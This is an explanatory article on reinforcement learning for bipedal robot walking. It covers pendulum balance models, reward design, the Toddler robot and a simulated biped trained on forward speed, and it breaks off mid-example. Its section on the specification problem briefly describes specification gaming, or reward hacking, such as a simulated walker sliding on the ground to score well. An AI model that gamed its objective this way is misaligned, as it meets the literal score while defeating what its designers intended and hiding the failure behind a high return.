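# Teaching a two-legged robot to balance by rewarding progress: what the reward specifies and what it leaves out

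## Why walking is easy to score and hard to write as rules

Researchers have built computer-controlled legged machines since the late 1960s. Bipedal robots, which walk on two legs, remain appealing because people designed stairs, doorways and workplaces for human bodies. For decades engineers worked out a robot's walk from equations of motion. Over the past ten years many have turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The designer writes the formula for the score, which for walking can be as simple as the distance covered, and the program learns the leg movements during training.

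A formula that rewards distance gives the same score for ten metres whether the robot strides, hops or shuffles. Designers accept this because specifying in advance what the legs should do is harder than it sounds, even when the robot is only standing still.

### A body that falls unless something stops it

The simplest model of a standing biped is an inverted pendulum. It puts all the robot's mass at one point, the centre of mass, at height h above the ground on a weightless leg. Suppose the foot presses on the ground at a single point and the mass drifts a small horizontal distance x away from the spot directly above it. Gravity then accelerates the mass further in the same direction:

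x″ = (g/h) x

Here x″ is the horizontal acceleration and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A hanging pendulum obeys nearly the same equation with a minus sign, which is why it swings back. The plus sign means that the mass accelerates in the direction of the lean, which increases the lean. A robot that starts at rest with a lean x₀ has a lean of x₀ cosh(ωt) after t seconds, where ω = √(g/h). With the mass 1 metre up, ω is about 3.1 per second, so once the fall is under way the lean grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.32 seconds. A lean of one centimetre becomes about 11 centimetres in one second and more than half a metre in a second and a half.

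Real feet have some area, which lets the robot resist tipping. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots*, a handbook chapter by Pierre-Brice Wieber, Russ Tedrake and Scott Kuindersma, sets out the general case. The centre of pressure, p, is the average position of the ground's many small pushes on the soles. On level ground, with the mass at a constant height and little rotation of the body, the equation becomes x″ = (g/h)(x − p), so the mass always accelerates away from p. A robot that starts to tip forward can press down with its toes, which moves p ahead of the mass and accelerates the mass backward.

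A foot can push on the ground but cannot pull on it, so the centre of pressure stays inside the support polygon, the area enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points of contact. On one leg, that area is roughly the sole. The capture point is the position of the mass plus its speed divided by ω. If it lies inside the support polygon, the robot can come to rest without a step. Otherwise, the robot has to move a foot, or else swing its trunk and arms, which helps a little. When a robot walks at 1 metre per second with its mass 1 metre above the ground, the capture point is 32 centimetres ahead of the mass, past the toes of most feet. At an ordinary walking pace, the robot therefore usually cannot stop without another step, and its balance depends on where that foot lands.

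A walking robot is hard to control partly because no motor acts directly on its trunk. A robot with N motorised joints has N + 6 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, because the trunk can also shift in three directions and rotate in three. Engineers call such a machine underactuated. The legs can steer the trunk only by pushing against the ground, and when both feet are in the air, the centre of mass follows the path of a thrown stone whatever the legs do. Each leg also alternates between stance, with the foot on the ground, and swing, with the foot in the air, and every touchdown abruptly changes which forces are available.

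Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, combines these difficulties in a thought experiment about a spacecraft with two weak thrusters. The pilot can move the thrusters around the hull only while they are off, and can fire them only in certain places. To have a thruster in a useful position later, the pilot has to give up control now. A walking robot does the same when it swings a leg, because the leg can't push on the ground while it moves into place for the next step.

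Early builders avoided most of this by making their robots walk slowly. Until the end of the 1970s, legged robots used static (or quasi-static) walking, which keeps the centre of mass above the feet so that a robot frozen in mid-step would stay upright. In dynamic walking, which a biped at Tokyo University first demonstrated in the early 1980s, the centre of mass leaves the support polygon (the area spanned by the feet on the ground), so the robot begins to fall and must place its next foot in time to catch itself. Dynamic walking is faster and closer to how people walk.

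### A table of cases, and a better alternative

Walking could be written as a list of rules such as "if the knee is at this angle and bending at this speed, apply this much force", but the list would be very long. Even for a simple biped with ten joints, dividing each joint's angle into five ranges and its speed into another five gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁴ entries. A computer that filled in a million entries a second would need about three years to finish.

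The list would still be far too coarse. If an ankle turns through 100 degrees, each of its five ranges spans 20 degrees, and turning the ankle that far moves a mass 1 metre above it by about a third of a metre. A single entry would have to cover both a robot that is standing comfortably and one that can no longer avoid falling. Halving the width of every range would make the list about a million times longer. The list also omits the tilt of the trunk, the slope and slipperiness of the floor, and whether somebody has just pushed the robot.

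In practice, though, engineers don't write a separate rule for each case. Model-based control, the main rival to reinforcement learning, uses the equations of physics, and one set of equations covers all 10¹⁴ cases and everything between them. Its classic tool is the zero moment point, the point about which the ground's forces have no tipping effect. On flat ground, this is the same as the centre of pressure. The designer uses the pendulum equation in reverse. In the usual sequence, as Tedrake describes it, the planner first chooses footsteps, then finds a motion of the centre of mass that keeps the zero moment point within them, and finally computes the joint movements that produce both the footsteps and that motion. Honda's ASIMO is the best-known robot of this kind.

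In model predictive control, the computer takes the robot's current state, solves for a good motion over the next couple of steps, carries out the beginning of it, and then solves again from the robot's new state. *Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* reviews the published walking methods of ASIMO, Toyota's Partner, Sony's QRIO, the Japanese HRP-2 and several others. It concludes that all of them are variants of one scheme, predictive control of the centre of mass relative to the points of contact, and that "the rest is details." Later versions on HRP-2 chose foot positions during the walk instead of following a fixed list.

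Honda's P2 used model-based methods to walk with unprecedented versatility in 1996, long before learned controllers were competitive. Even *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), a paper on learned control, acknowledges that model-based methods reliably produce steady walking on flat ground. Unlike trial and error, these methods also let the designer show by calculation that the robot can avoid a fall from a given state, as long as the assumptions hold.

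The weakness is in the assumptions. A single zero moment point exists only when all the contacts lie in one plane. The simple pendulum equation assumes that the centre of mass stays at a constant height and that the feet do not slip. The horizontal force on a foot that grips cannot exceed the vertical force times the friction coefficient μ, so the mass cannot accelerate sideways faster than μg. The pendulum equation then limits the horizontal distance between the mass and the centre of pressure to μh, where h is the height of the mass. On a very slippery floor, with μ at 0.1 and the mass 1 metre up, the foot will slip if a plan calls for a distance of more than 10 centimetres.

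Keeping the zero moment point well inside the sole is also a cautious rule, and in general it is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable walking. Some bipeds walk well on point feet, which are too small to leave any margin.

Engineers can drop these simplifications one by one, because the full equations of motion hold on gravel as well as on concrete, but each one they drop makes the computation heavier. In *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024) list among the obstacles the computation needed to solve such large problems in real time and uncertainty about contact with the ground. A doctoral thesis of November 2026, *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation*, reports that predictive controllers using pendulum models "can struggle on slippery, deformable, or uneven terrain". It keeps the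 model-based controller to generate sensible gaits and has a learned controller start from those, so the two approaches are less separate than their advocates sometimes suggest.

### Scoring the walk instead

Measuring a robot's progress takes one subtraction, its position now minus its position a moment ago. The same subtraction works on gravel, after a shove, and for a robot with a different number of joints. Heess, Merel and Wang (2017) write in *Producing flexible behaviours in simulated environments* that the goal of Go, winning, is easy to define, whereas a backflip or even a jump is hard to describe. They rewarded simple high-level objectives, such as moving forward without falling, and let the movements emerge. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, had already recommended reinforcement learning for "hard-to-engineer behaviors", which surely include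 walking.

The policy is the function that turns what the robot senses (joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the trunk, perhaps a command to walk at a certain speed) into motor commands. In current work it is nearly always a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers that are close to random before training. At each time step the policy issues a command, the body moves, and a formula written by the designer turns the result into a number, the reward. Each attempt, called an episode, ends after a fixed time or when the robot triggers a termination rule, for instance when the trunk drops below a certain height.

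What the training tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, determines how far ahead the consequences of a bad step matter. At 50 commands a second and γ = 0.99, a reward one second away counts for about 61 per cent of its full value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent.

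The algorithm learns by adding some randomness to the commands, running many episodes, and checking whether each command led to a higher or lower return than is typical from that situation. It then adjusts the network to make the better commands more likely. Ha and colleagues report that one such algorithm, proximal policy optimization, has been especially popular for legged robots.

Balance enters through the termination rule, which ends the episode when the robot falls. Suppose the reward at each time step equals the distance covered in metres, without discounting. A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and falls after two seconds has a return of 2, while one that stays up for twenty seconds at the same speed has a return of 20. The designer therefore expects nearly all the available reward to depend on staying upright, even though the formula has no term for balance and nobody tells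 the policy to press with its toes when the robot tips forward.

This training takes far more attempts than a physical robot would survive. Falls break parts, and somebody has to stand the robot up again after each one. Designers therefore train the policy in a simulator, a program that computes how the body would move, and then run the finished policy on the physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Ha and colleagues cite a simulator that produces nearly a million time steps of experience per second. Since no simulator matches reality exactly, designers vary the simulated bodies and floors so that the policy has to cope with all of them. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes training a single policy to control thousands of simulated humanoids with different physical parameters as they encounter trips, slips, shoves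 and varied terrain. The company says this produces years of practice in a few hours of computing.

Ha and colleagues advise some skepticism about the term "model-free", which people often use for these algorithms, because the simulator is itself a model made from the laws of physics. The physics is now in the simulator instead of the controller, and so are some of the old assumptions. Most simulators treat contact as rigid, for example, so soft ground can be a problem for learned controllers too.

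### Sparse rewards and progress rewards

Distance can enter the reward in more than one way, and the choice decides whether the robot learns anything. A sparse reward comes only at rare events, such as 1 for reaching a door ten metres away and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy twitches and falls thousands of times, scoring 0 on every attempt. An attempt that lurches half a metre towards the door scores the same as one that collapses on the spot, so the algorithm can't tell which was better. A penalty given only for falling is also sparse, and the robot can avoid it by standing still.

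The robot receives a progress reward at every time step for moving forward or for matching a commanded velocity. The simplest version is the change in position, r = x(now) − x(before). When these rewards are added up over an episode without discounting, the intermediate positions cancel, leaving the final position minus the starting one. A robot rewarded for each centimetre therefore has the same return as a robot rewarded once, at the end, for the total distance. But the step-by-step reward arrives sooner, which links each gain to the command that produced it, and a robot that lurches forward half a metre already scores higher than one that doesn't move.

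When the robot has to walk at a set speed, designers commonly use a formula such as exp(−c(v* − v)²), where v* is the commanded velocity, v is the actual velocity and c is a constant. It equals 1 when the two velocities match and shrinks towards 0 as the error grows. With c = 4, an error of half a metre per second reduces it to 0.37. Neither formula includes the knees, the arms or the length of a step.

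In practice, most designers also add shaping, extra terms that guide learning towards the behaviour they want, and often a survival bonus, a constant reward for every time step before the episode ends. For four-legged robots, Ha and colleagues list about a dozen quantities that designers commonly reward or penalise, including joint torque, vertical bouncing and sudden changes of command. They say there are no general rules for choosing the terms. Engineers adjust the weights by hand, look at what the robot does, and adjust them again. Reinforcement learning therefore shifts some of the work of designing the controller to designing the reward.

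### How common learned walking has become

Learned walking is now standard at several leading humanoid makers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) quotes Kuindersma on treating a leg as a linear inverted pendulum: "That's just gone by the wayside." Kuindersma co-wrote the handbook chapter on pendulum models and worked at Boston Dynamics until recently. A reinforcement-learning policy now handles balance and coordination on the company's Atlas robot. *Kinematics-Aware Multi-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Force-Capable Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes learned humanoid walking as mature and ready for physical robots.

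Georgia Tech (2026) reported that a controller trained in simulation took a tall, heavy humanoid across sand, gravel, wet grass, slopes and stairs, including surfaces absent from its training. The team found that it outperformed the manufacturer's controller, but the university's account leaves out how the manufacturer built that controller, so the result is weak evidence about whether learning works better than modelling. The two approaches have been compared directly on the biped Digit.

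It is harder to establish how many robots in use walk this way. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments of humanoids above 22,000 in the first half of 2026, but that figure does not separate robots with learned controllers from others. Learning has also not fully solved walking. "Not reliably," answered Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, when Quanta Magazine asked whether the robot could handle any staircase or doorway.

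### The specification problem

Distance covered is a proxy, a quantity that a computer can calculate and that stands in for what the designer wants. The designer probably wants the robot to walk upright to wherever it is sent, without wearing out its motors, shaking its cargo or frightening anyone. The formula leaves out most of this. The specification problem is the difficulty of stating an objective that captures all of it.

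Often the gap does no harm. The formula doesn't specify how the knee bends, and training finds a way that is fine or even better than what an engineer would have chosen. But sometimes the robot scores well in a way nobody intended, like the simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also commonly called reward hacking. When a robot still falls over after a week of training, the designer can see from its low return that something is wrong. A robot that games the specification has a high return, so the score doesn't reveal the problem.

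Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the objective, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. They conclude that a strong algorithm may find a loophole that a weak one might never find, so a formula that worked well for years can fail when someone improves the training.

They also use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. By that standard, the specification for a walking robot includes the termination rule, the simulated floor, the strength of the simulated motors and any human movement the robot has to copy. A designer who says "we only rewarded forward motion" may have determined much of the gait through these other choices.

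Any experiment in learned walking therefore raises the questions of what the designer specified and what was left to the learner. Press coverage tends to describe very different cases in the same words. Heess and colleagues specified forward progress, the bodies and the terrain, and left the movements to training, which produced robust locomotion that often did not look human. Engineers also used reinforcement learning for the Atlas manoeuvres in the RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025), with about 150 million simulator runs for each manoeuvre, but the policy tracked recorded human motion adapted to the robot's body. The recording fixed the style of the movement, so training had to find only how to follow it without falling over.

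## A small robot that learned to walk in twenty minutes

Researchers were training physical bipeds by trial and error well before fast simulators made the method common. Benbrahim and Franklin (1997), in *Biped Dynamic Walking Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe an aluminium robot with motors at its ankles, knees and hips, which walked while holding the handle of a cart like the ones babies push. The cart kept the robot from falling sideways, but the robot's shoulders and hands turned freely, so the cart gave no support forward or backward and the robot had to learn to balance in those directions.

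Benbrahim and Franklin set limits on the robot's posture and height, left it free to move in any way within them, and included no term for distance in the reward. The robot failed if its trunk leaned more than 36 degrees or its body, normally about 70 centimetres up, sank below 60. To make it lift its feet, they added imaginary obstacles that slid along the floor towards it at the desired walking speed, and penalised it when its free foot hit one. They also penalised energy use. The obstacle and energy terms made up less than 5 per cent of the total signal, so nearly all the signal concerned posture and height.

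Much of the walk came from sources other than the reward. Benbrahim and Franklin first trained a small neural network, which produced the six joint angles, to copy ready-made stepping patterns. It then practised in a simulator that they had adjusted to resemble the physical robot. On the real machine, it lasted less than three seconds on average. They then added a simple controller that corrected the hips whenever the trunk leaned more than 18 degrees. These corrections helped keep the robot upright, and the network learned from each one. After about three hours of walking, and three more lost to falls and restarts, the robot could walk in steps of about 10 centimetres.

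The ready-made patterns held the body at a constant height, which requires a bent knee. In training, the robot learned to lock the knee of its supporting leg instead, and the network commanded the joint past its mechanical stop to keep it locked. The reward had no term for knees, but a locked leg dependably keeps the body above the height limit. Training also cut the share of time the posture controller had to intervene from nearly 100 per cent to about 15. The paper's claim that the biped learned "without any previous knowledge about its dynamic model" is hard to accept, because the simulator was a model of its dynamics.

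### A body that already walks

The robot that learned in twenty minutes had no teaching controllers and no simulated practice. Its body helped it instead, through an effect that Tad McGeer, an aeronautical engineer by training, had studied in the 1980s. His *Passive Dynamic Walking* describes two-legged machines that settle into a steady gait on a shallow slope without motors or control. Such a machine loses energy through friction and foot impacts, and regains it from gravity as it descends. Toy makers had already used the same effect for decades.

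Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005) describe three powered descendants of these machines in *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*. One, from Cornell University, ran on 68 lines of code and used about as much energy as a person per unit of weight and distance. They estimate that Honda's ASIMO used about 16 times as much. Even at its best, though, the Cornell robot walked on only about 30 per cent of attempts.

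*Learning to Walk in 20 Minutes*, by Tedrake, Zhang and Seung, describes a robot nicknamed Toddler, which stands 44 centimetres tall and weighs about 2.9 kilograms, including its computer and batteries. It has nine degrees of freedom but only four motors, two at each ankle. One tilts the foot sideways (roll) and the other tilts it forward or back (pitch). The legs swing freely at the hip. Because the robot has no knees, it lifts each foot by rocking onto the other, like a penguin.

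When its ankle motors hold still, Toddler walks down a slope of 0.03 radians, a drop of 3 centimetres per metre, in steps of about 6.5 centimetres. Tedrake (2004), in *Applied Optimal Control for Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, worked out equations of motion for simplified versions of the robot and used them to choose the curve of its large feet, which sets the length and rhythm of its steps. The shape of the feet thus incorporates knowledge that another engineer might have put into a controller.

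On a level floor the unpowered robot rocks less and less until it stands still. It can stand because the centre of curvature of its feet lies above its centre of mass, so it rights itself like a weighted toy. Not every passive walker can do this. Coleman and Ruina (1997), in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, built one that was stable only in motion. Being able to stand matters a lot for a robot that learns by making mistakes, because when Toddler tried a bad policy, it usually came to a halt rather than falling.

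### Scoring one moment per step

To teach Toddler to walk on level ground, Tedrake and colleagues needed to measure how steady its gait was. They used a return map, which relates the robot's state at one point in each cycle to its state at the same point in the next. They recorded the state each time the left foot landed. From here on, a step runs from one left-foot landing to the next.

A rimless wheel, a hub with bare spokes that tips downhill from one spoke to the next, shows how the map works. Tedrake analyses one with spokes 45 degrees apart. Each landing removes half of the wheel's kinetic energy, and each step down the slope adds a fixed amount, c. If E is the energy just after a landing, the return map is:

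E(next) = ½ (E + c)

When E equals c, the gain and the loss cancel and every step repeats the last. This state is a fixed point of the map, which here means steady rolling. If the wheel starts with 2c, it has 1.5c after one step, 1.25c after two and 1.125c after three. The difference from c halves with each step, and this factor of one half is the eigenvalue of the map at the fixed point. Small disturbances die away if the eigenvalue is less than 1 in magnitude and grow if it is more than 1.

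Toddler's map has 17 dimensions (nine positions and nine velocities, minus one fixed by the choice of event), so it has 17 eigenvalues. Each describes how fast one kind of disturbance fades, and the largest determines how long a full recovery takes.

The reward was a cost, a number for the robot to make as small as possible:

g = ½ |x − x_d|²

Here x is the state when the left foot lands and x_d is the desired state at that moment. The researchers took x_d from Toddler's own unpowered walk down the 0.03 radian slope. The learner was designed to lower the long-run average cost per step. When the robot rocks in place on a level floor, most of the variables stay near zero. The main exception is the speed at which the body rolls sideways, which had a target of 1.0 radian per second. Landing at 0.6 radians per second therefore gives a cost of ½ × 0.4², or 0.08, compared with 0.5 for a robot at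 rest.

Nothing in the formula measures progress. The state does not include the robot's position on the floor, and Tedrake's thesis reports that training began with Toddler walking in place. Forward motion came from a separate controller, which he wrote by hand. An operator set the speed with a joystick, the pitch motors leaned the robot forward, and the free hip let the raised leg swing ahead. The learner had to keep the robot rocking from side to side by the right amount. The formula did not specify when or how hard the ankles should push between landings, so the learner could choose.

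### How the robot learned from each step

Toddler's policy was in effect a table with only 35 entries, one for each combination of five ranges of the body's sideways angle and seven ranges of its rolling speed. Each entry held a number that set the sideways tilt of the ankle, and every number started at zero.

At the start of each step the algorithm added a small random amount to every entry, and the robot walked with the altered table until its left foot landed again. The algorithm then compared the result with what it had expected:

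δ = g(xₙ) + γĴ(xₙ₊₁) − Ĵ(xₙ)

Ĵ(x) is the algorithm's running estimate of the cost to come from state x, and γ is a discount factor. A negative δ means that the step went better than expected. Each entry wᵢ then changed by:

Δwᵢ = −ηδeᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the change. The term eᵢ is the random amount the algorithm had just added to the entry, if the robot used that entry during the step, plus a decayed remainder from earlier steps. Suppose the algorithm had raised an entry by 0.004, η is 10 and δ is −0.03. The entry then rises permanently by 0.0012. If δ were +0.03, it would fall by the same amount. A single step is weak evidence because sensor noise and bumps in the floor also affect the cost, but the helpful changes accumulate over hundreds of steps. The random changes were so small that people watching the robot could rarely see them.

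The estimate Ĵ was even cruder. It was a table of 11 entries based only on the rolling speed, and the algorithm corrected it after every step. Without the estimate, a lucky starting position would make a policy look good. Collins and colleagues report that learning was extremely slow when they left the estimate out. When they erased the policy but kept the estimate from an earlier session, the robot performed well within a few steps and finished learning in about two minutes.

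Learning worked best with γ between 0 and 0.2, so a random change made two steps earlier received at most 4 per cent of the credit. In his thesis, Tedrake attributes this partly to the flat floor, where the robot never needed a manoeuvre whose benefit appeared only several steps later.

### Results, and what the eigenvalues show

A hand-written script moved Toddler to a new starting position every ten seconds, or sooner if the robot had stopped, and favoured the positions the robot had experienced least. In the first few trials the ankles supplied too little energy and the rocking died out. Within a minute the robot was lifting its feet on nearly every step, the minimum for its motion to count as walking. It settled into the desired gait within 20 minutes, or about 960 steps. Collins and colleagues later reported that the same robot typically took 10 minutes.

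Before training, the return map measured on a level floor had one fixed point, at zero rolling speed, where the robot stands still. After training, the only fixed point was at the target of 1.0 radian per second, and Toddler approached it from every starting speed the researchers tested. The slope of the map there suggested an eigenvalue of 0.5, the same as the rimless wheel's.

To measure recovery while the robot walked rather than rocked in place, Tedrake and colleagues started it from many states and calculated how quickly the deviations shrank. They compared the learned policy with the unpowered robot and with two controllers they had designed by hand. One moved the ankles in a fixed rhythm, which worked until something knocked the robot out of time with it. The other tilted the supporting ankle by a set amount whenever the body rolled outward past a certain angle and speed.

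| Controller | Surface | Trials | Largest eigenvalue | Deviation left after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (passive walking) | 0.027 radian slope | 63 | 0.88 | 53% |
| Hand-designed, fixed rhythm | Flat | 89 | 0.80 | 33% |
| Hand-designed, feedback | Flat | 58 | 0.78 | 29% |
| Learned | Flat | 42 | 0.74 | 22% |

The last column is the eigenvalue raised to the fifth power, so it applies to the part of a disturbance that fades most slowly. Learning gave the fastest recovery, but its lead over the better hand-designed controller is small and the paper gives no margins of error. Collins and colleagues later write that the learned controller recovers from most disturbances "in as little as one step", which seems generous because, with an eigenvalue of 0.74, about three-quarters of the slowest part remains after one step.

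A more basic limitation is that eigenvalues describe only small deviations from a steady gait. A robot could correct small errors quickly and still fall over after a moderate shove. In *A Disturbance Rejection Measure for Limit Cycle Walkers*, Hobbelen and Wisse (2007) judged the existing measures of a walker's resistance to disturbances unsatisfactory, including these eigenvalues, which they call Floquet multipliers. Thorson, in a thesis on the robustness of passive walkers, cites their finding that eigenvalues correlate poorly with real robustness in a model with curved feet, which Toddler also has.

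Toddler's behaviour on different floors is probably better evidence. The robot kept learning as it walked, and when it crossed from tiles to carpet it recovered its gait within a dozen steps. Someone had to adjust the hand-designed controllers for each surface. This shows that continuing to learn is useful, but not that the policy at any one moment was better than a well-tuned rule.

### How blank the slate was

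Tedrake and colleagues write that Toddler learned to walk "from a blank slate". This is true in the narrow sense that all 35 entries in its controller started at zero and every learning trial took place on the physical robot. But most bipeds would fall over with every entry at zero, while Toddler could already walk down a ramp and stand on level ground.

The researchers also made the search much smaller. Instead of controlling four motors using all 18 numbers in the robot's state, the policy learned one output that depended on two of them. They write that the choice of these two was "not arbitrary", because the hand-written feedback controllers had used the same ones. A symmetry rule made the left ankle mirror the right, so one table served both, and the joystick controller handled the pitch motors.

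Tedrake, Zhang and Seung (2004) acknowledge this in *Stochastic policy gradient reinforcement learning on a simple 3D biped*, an earlier account of the work. In the abstract, they use the term "blank-slate" but credit the robot's mechanics and a "dramatic reduction in the dimensionality of the learning problem". Collins and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the robot learned "without requiring any initial control knowledge", because the two variables came directly from earlier controllers. The most revealing observation may be in Tedrake's thesis, where he notes that most policies of this restricted kind produce either stable walking or stable standing, so few of the policies the learner could try would make the robot fall.

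The cost function set a target once per step, and the robot's feet, distribution of mass and free hip largely determined how it moved from one landing to the next. A robot with powered hips and knees could reach the same state at landing through many different movements, including jerky and wasteful ones, and the same formula would score them all alike. Tedrake and colleagues also took the target from the robot itself, by putting it on a ramp and measuring how it walked, so they didn't have to work out what good walking looks like. Humanoid robots don't walk by themselves, so their designers often use recordings of people instead.

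Benbrahim and Franklin's robot had more joints and a body that did less to help it walk, and it needed ready-made patterns, a simulator and a corrective controller to learn. Tedrake and colleagues expected problems using their own method on more complicated robots. When more joints vary at random, it is harder to tell which change improved the step, so the robot has to take more steps to find out. The return map also depends on the robot repeating its movements before it has learned anything. For a conventional humanoid, they suggested starting with a controller that could already walk and using learning to improve it. The researchers who later trained bipeds from scratch, without bodies that helped them walk, did so in simulation.

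## A simulated biped rewarded for forward speed

The simulated biped in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) collapses unless its motors work together, whereas Toddler could stand and rock before it had learned anything. A hundred times per simulated second, the policy received 33 numbers describing the body's position and motion and sent a torque, or twisting force, to each of ten motorised joints. The policy was a neural network with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 35 in Toddler's table. It had no stepping patterns, recordings of people or hand-written controller to copy.

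The reward at each time step was:

r = v − 10⁻⁵|u|² − 10⁻⁵|f|² + 0.2

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, |u|² is the sum of the squared joint torques, and |f|² is the sum of the squared impact forces. The constant 0.2 is a survival bonus. An episode lasted at most 2,000 time steps, or 20 seconds, and ended early if the centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres.

The coefficients set how much each term counts relative to speed. A squared-torque total of 10,000, in the simulator's units, lowers the reward as much as moving 0.1 metres per second more slowly, and the bonus raises it as much as moving 0.2 metres per second faster. The formula has no term for posture, balance, knees or feet.

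Training alternated between collecting a batch of 50,000 time steps (about eight minutes of simulated time) and updating the policy. After 1,000 batches, the biped had a fast, smooth gait that Schulman and colleagues call "effectively completely stable". Each run took about two hours on a 16-core computer and covered 5.8 days of simulated time. Schulman and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could plausibly learn the same way if someone could keep resetting it and stop it from damaging itself.

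They also taught the biped to stand up from lying on its back, with this reward:

r = −(h − 1.5)² − 10⁻⁵|u|²

The head height h is in metres. Ignoring the torque cost, a robot with its head at 0.2 metres scores −1.69 per time step, one sitting with its head at 0.8 scores −0.49, and one with its head at 1.5 scores 0. The formula doesn't specify whether the robot should roll over first or push up with its arms. A robot can also get stuck halfway. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which used a similar height reward for a simulated humanoid, describes the difficulty as giving up the immediate reward for sitting to get the delayed reward for standing. Schulman and colleagues' biped did learn to stand.

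### How balance comes out of a reward for speed

At the start of training the robot soon falls, but not always in the same way, because its commands vary at random. Suppose a leg happens to push at the right moment in one attempt, and the robot stays up for 60 time steps instead of 40. It collects reward for 20 more steps, so this attempt probably has a higher return than the others.

The algorithm then has to work out which of the 60 commands helped. It uses a second network, V, which learns to predict the discounted reward still to come from any state of the body. As in Toddler's algorithm, but with rewards in place of costs, δ measures how much better or worse each command turned out than V had predicted:

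δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where sₜ is the state at time step t, rₜ is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) is the further reward predicted from state s. As an invented example, suppose the robot is tipping forward and V predicts a further reward of 30. A lucky push earns a reward of 1.2 for that time step and brings the robot to a state where V predicts 45. With γ = 0.99, δₜ is 1.2 + 44.55 − 30, or 15.75. The push gets credit as soon as the predicted reward rises, before the extra reward arrives.

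This works only as well as V predicts, and early in training V predicts badly. Schulman and colleagues therefore combine each δ with those that follow it, in what they call the generalized advantage estimator:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The result, Âₜ, estimates the command's advantage, which is how much better it was than what the policy usually does in that state. The new setting, λ, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much the estimate relies on V. At λ = 0 only the first δ counts, so any error in V directly affects the estimate. At λ = 1 the predictions in between cancel, leaving the discounted rewards the robot actually received minus V(sₜ). This removes most of the dependence on V but adds the random variation from every later command. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.97, the δ from half a second after the command counts about 13 per cent as much as the first. The biped learned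 best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99.

The advantages then go into the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy:

g = average over attempts of Σₜ Âₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

θ stands for all of the network's adjustable numbers, and πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability (or, for continuously varying torques, the probability density) that the network assigns to the command aₜ in the state sₜ. ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is a list with one entry per adjustable number, and it gives the direction of change that most increases this probability. Multiplying by Âₜ makes a command more likely if it did better than usual and less likely if it did worse. Σₜ adds up these products over the whole attempt. The algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the batch describes only what happened under the old policy.

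The robot then tries again with a slightly better policy. A batch of half-second attempts contains 1,000 falls, while a batch from a robot that always lasts the full 20 seconds contains 25 attempts and no falls. As the most common kinds of falls disappear, rarer kinds account for more of the difference between good and bad attempts, so the updates increasingly correct those.

If the method represents balance anywhere, it does so in the value function V, which should come to predict little reward from postures that usually lead to a fall. Stepping follows from the physics, because at a walking pace the robot's capture point is usually past its toes. Unless the robot keeps placing a foot in front of itself, it falls and loses the rest of its reward.

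### Why a finish line teaches almost nothing

With a sparse reward, such as a single point for crossing a finish line, all 1,000 attempts in the first batch score 0. V learns to predict 0, so every δ is 0 + 0 − 0, every advantage is 0, and the update does not change the policy. If one untrained attempt in a million crossed the line (an invented figure that may be too high), the robot would succeed about once in a training run of 1,000 batches.

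*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes learning under such rewards as a random walk through the space of possible policies. With no gradient to follow, only noise changes the policy. In d dimensions, where d is at least 3, a random walk that starts at distance R from a target has probability (r/R)^(d−2) of ever coming within distance r of it. With 10,000 dimensions and r equal to 99 per cent of R, that probability is less than 1 in 10⁴³. The number is only an illustration, because good policies don't form a neat ball, but it shows why relying on chance is a poor way to train a large network.

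Learning stalls most when random movement never reaches the reward. *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* (2023) gave simulated bodies a point only when they exceeded a certain speed. Trained with proximal policy optimization, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker reached the reward, but a body modelled on half a cheetah did not.

A different kind of algorithm can also learn from failed attempts. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with a reward of 1 given only near a goal. Their method learns which states tend to follow which others, so even an attempt that misses the goal helps it learn how to reach the place where that attempt ended. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal when the networks had 4 layers, but walked there upright when they had 16.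 The usual warning about sparse rewards is therefore too broad, though it still holds for the policy gradient described here.

### A lunge against a walk

Throwing the body at the goal can also be the best policy under a progress reward. The following example uses invented speeds with the reward of Schulman and colleagues, ignoring the costs of torque and impact. One policy lunges forward at 3 metres per second and falls after 50 time steps. Another walks at 1 metre per second and never falls. With the bonus, the lunge earns 3.2 per step and the walk 1.2. The discounted returns are:

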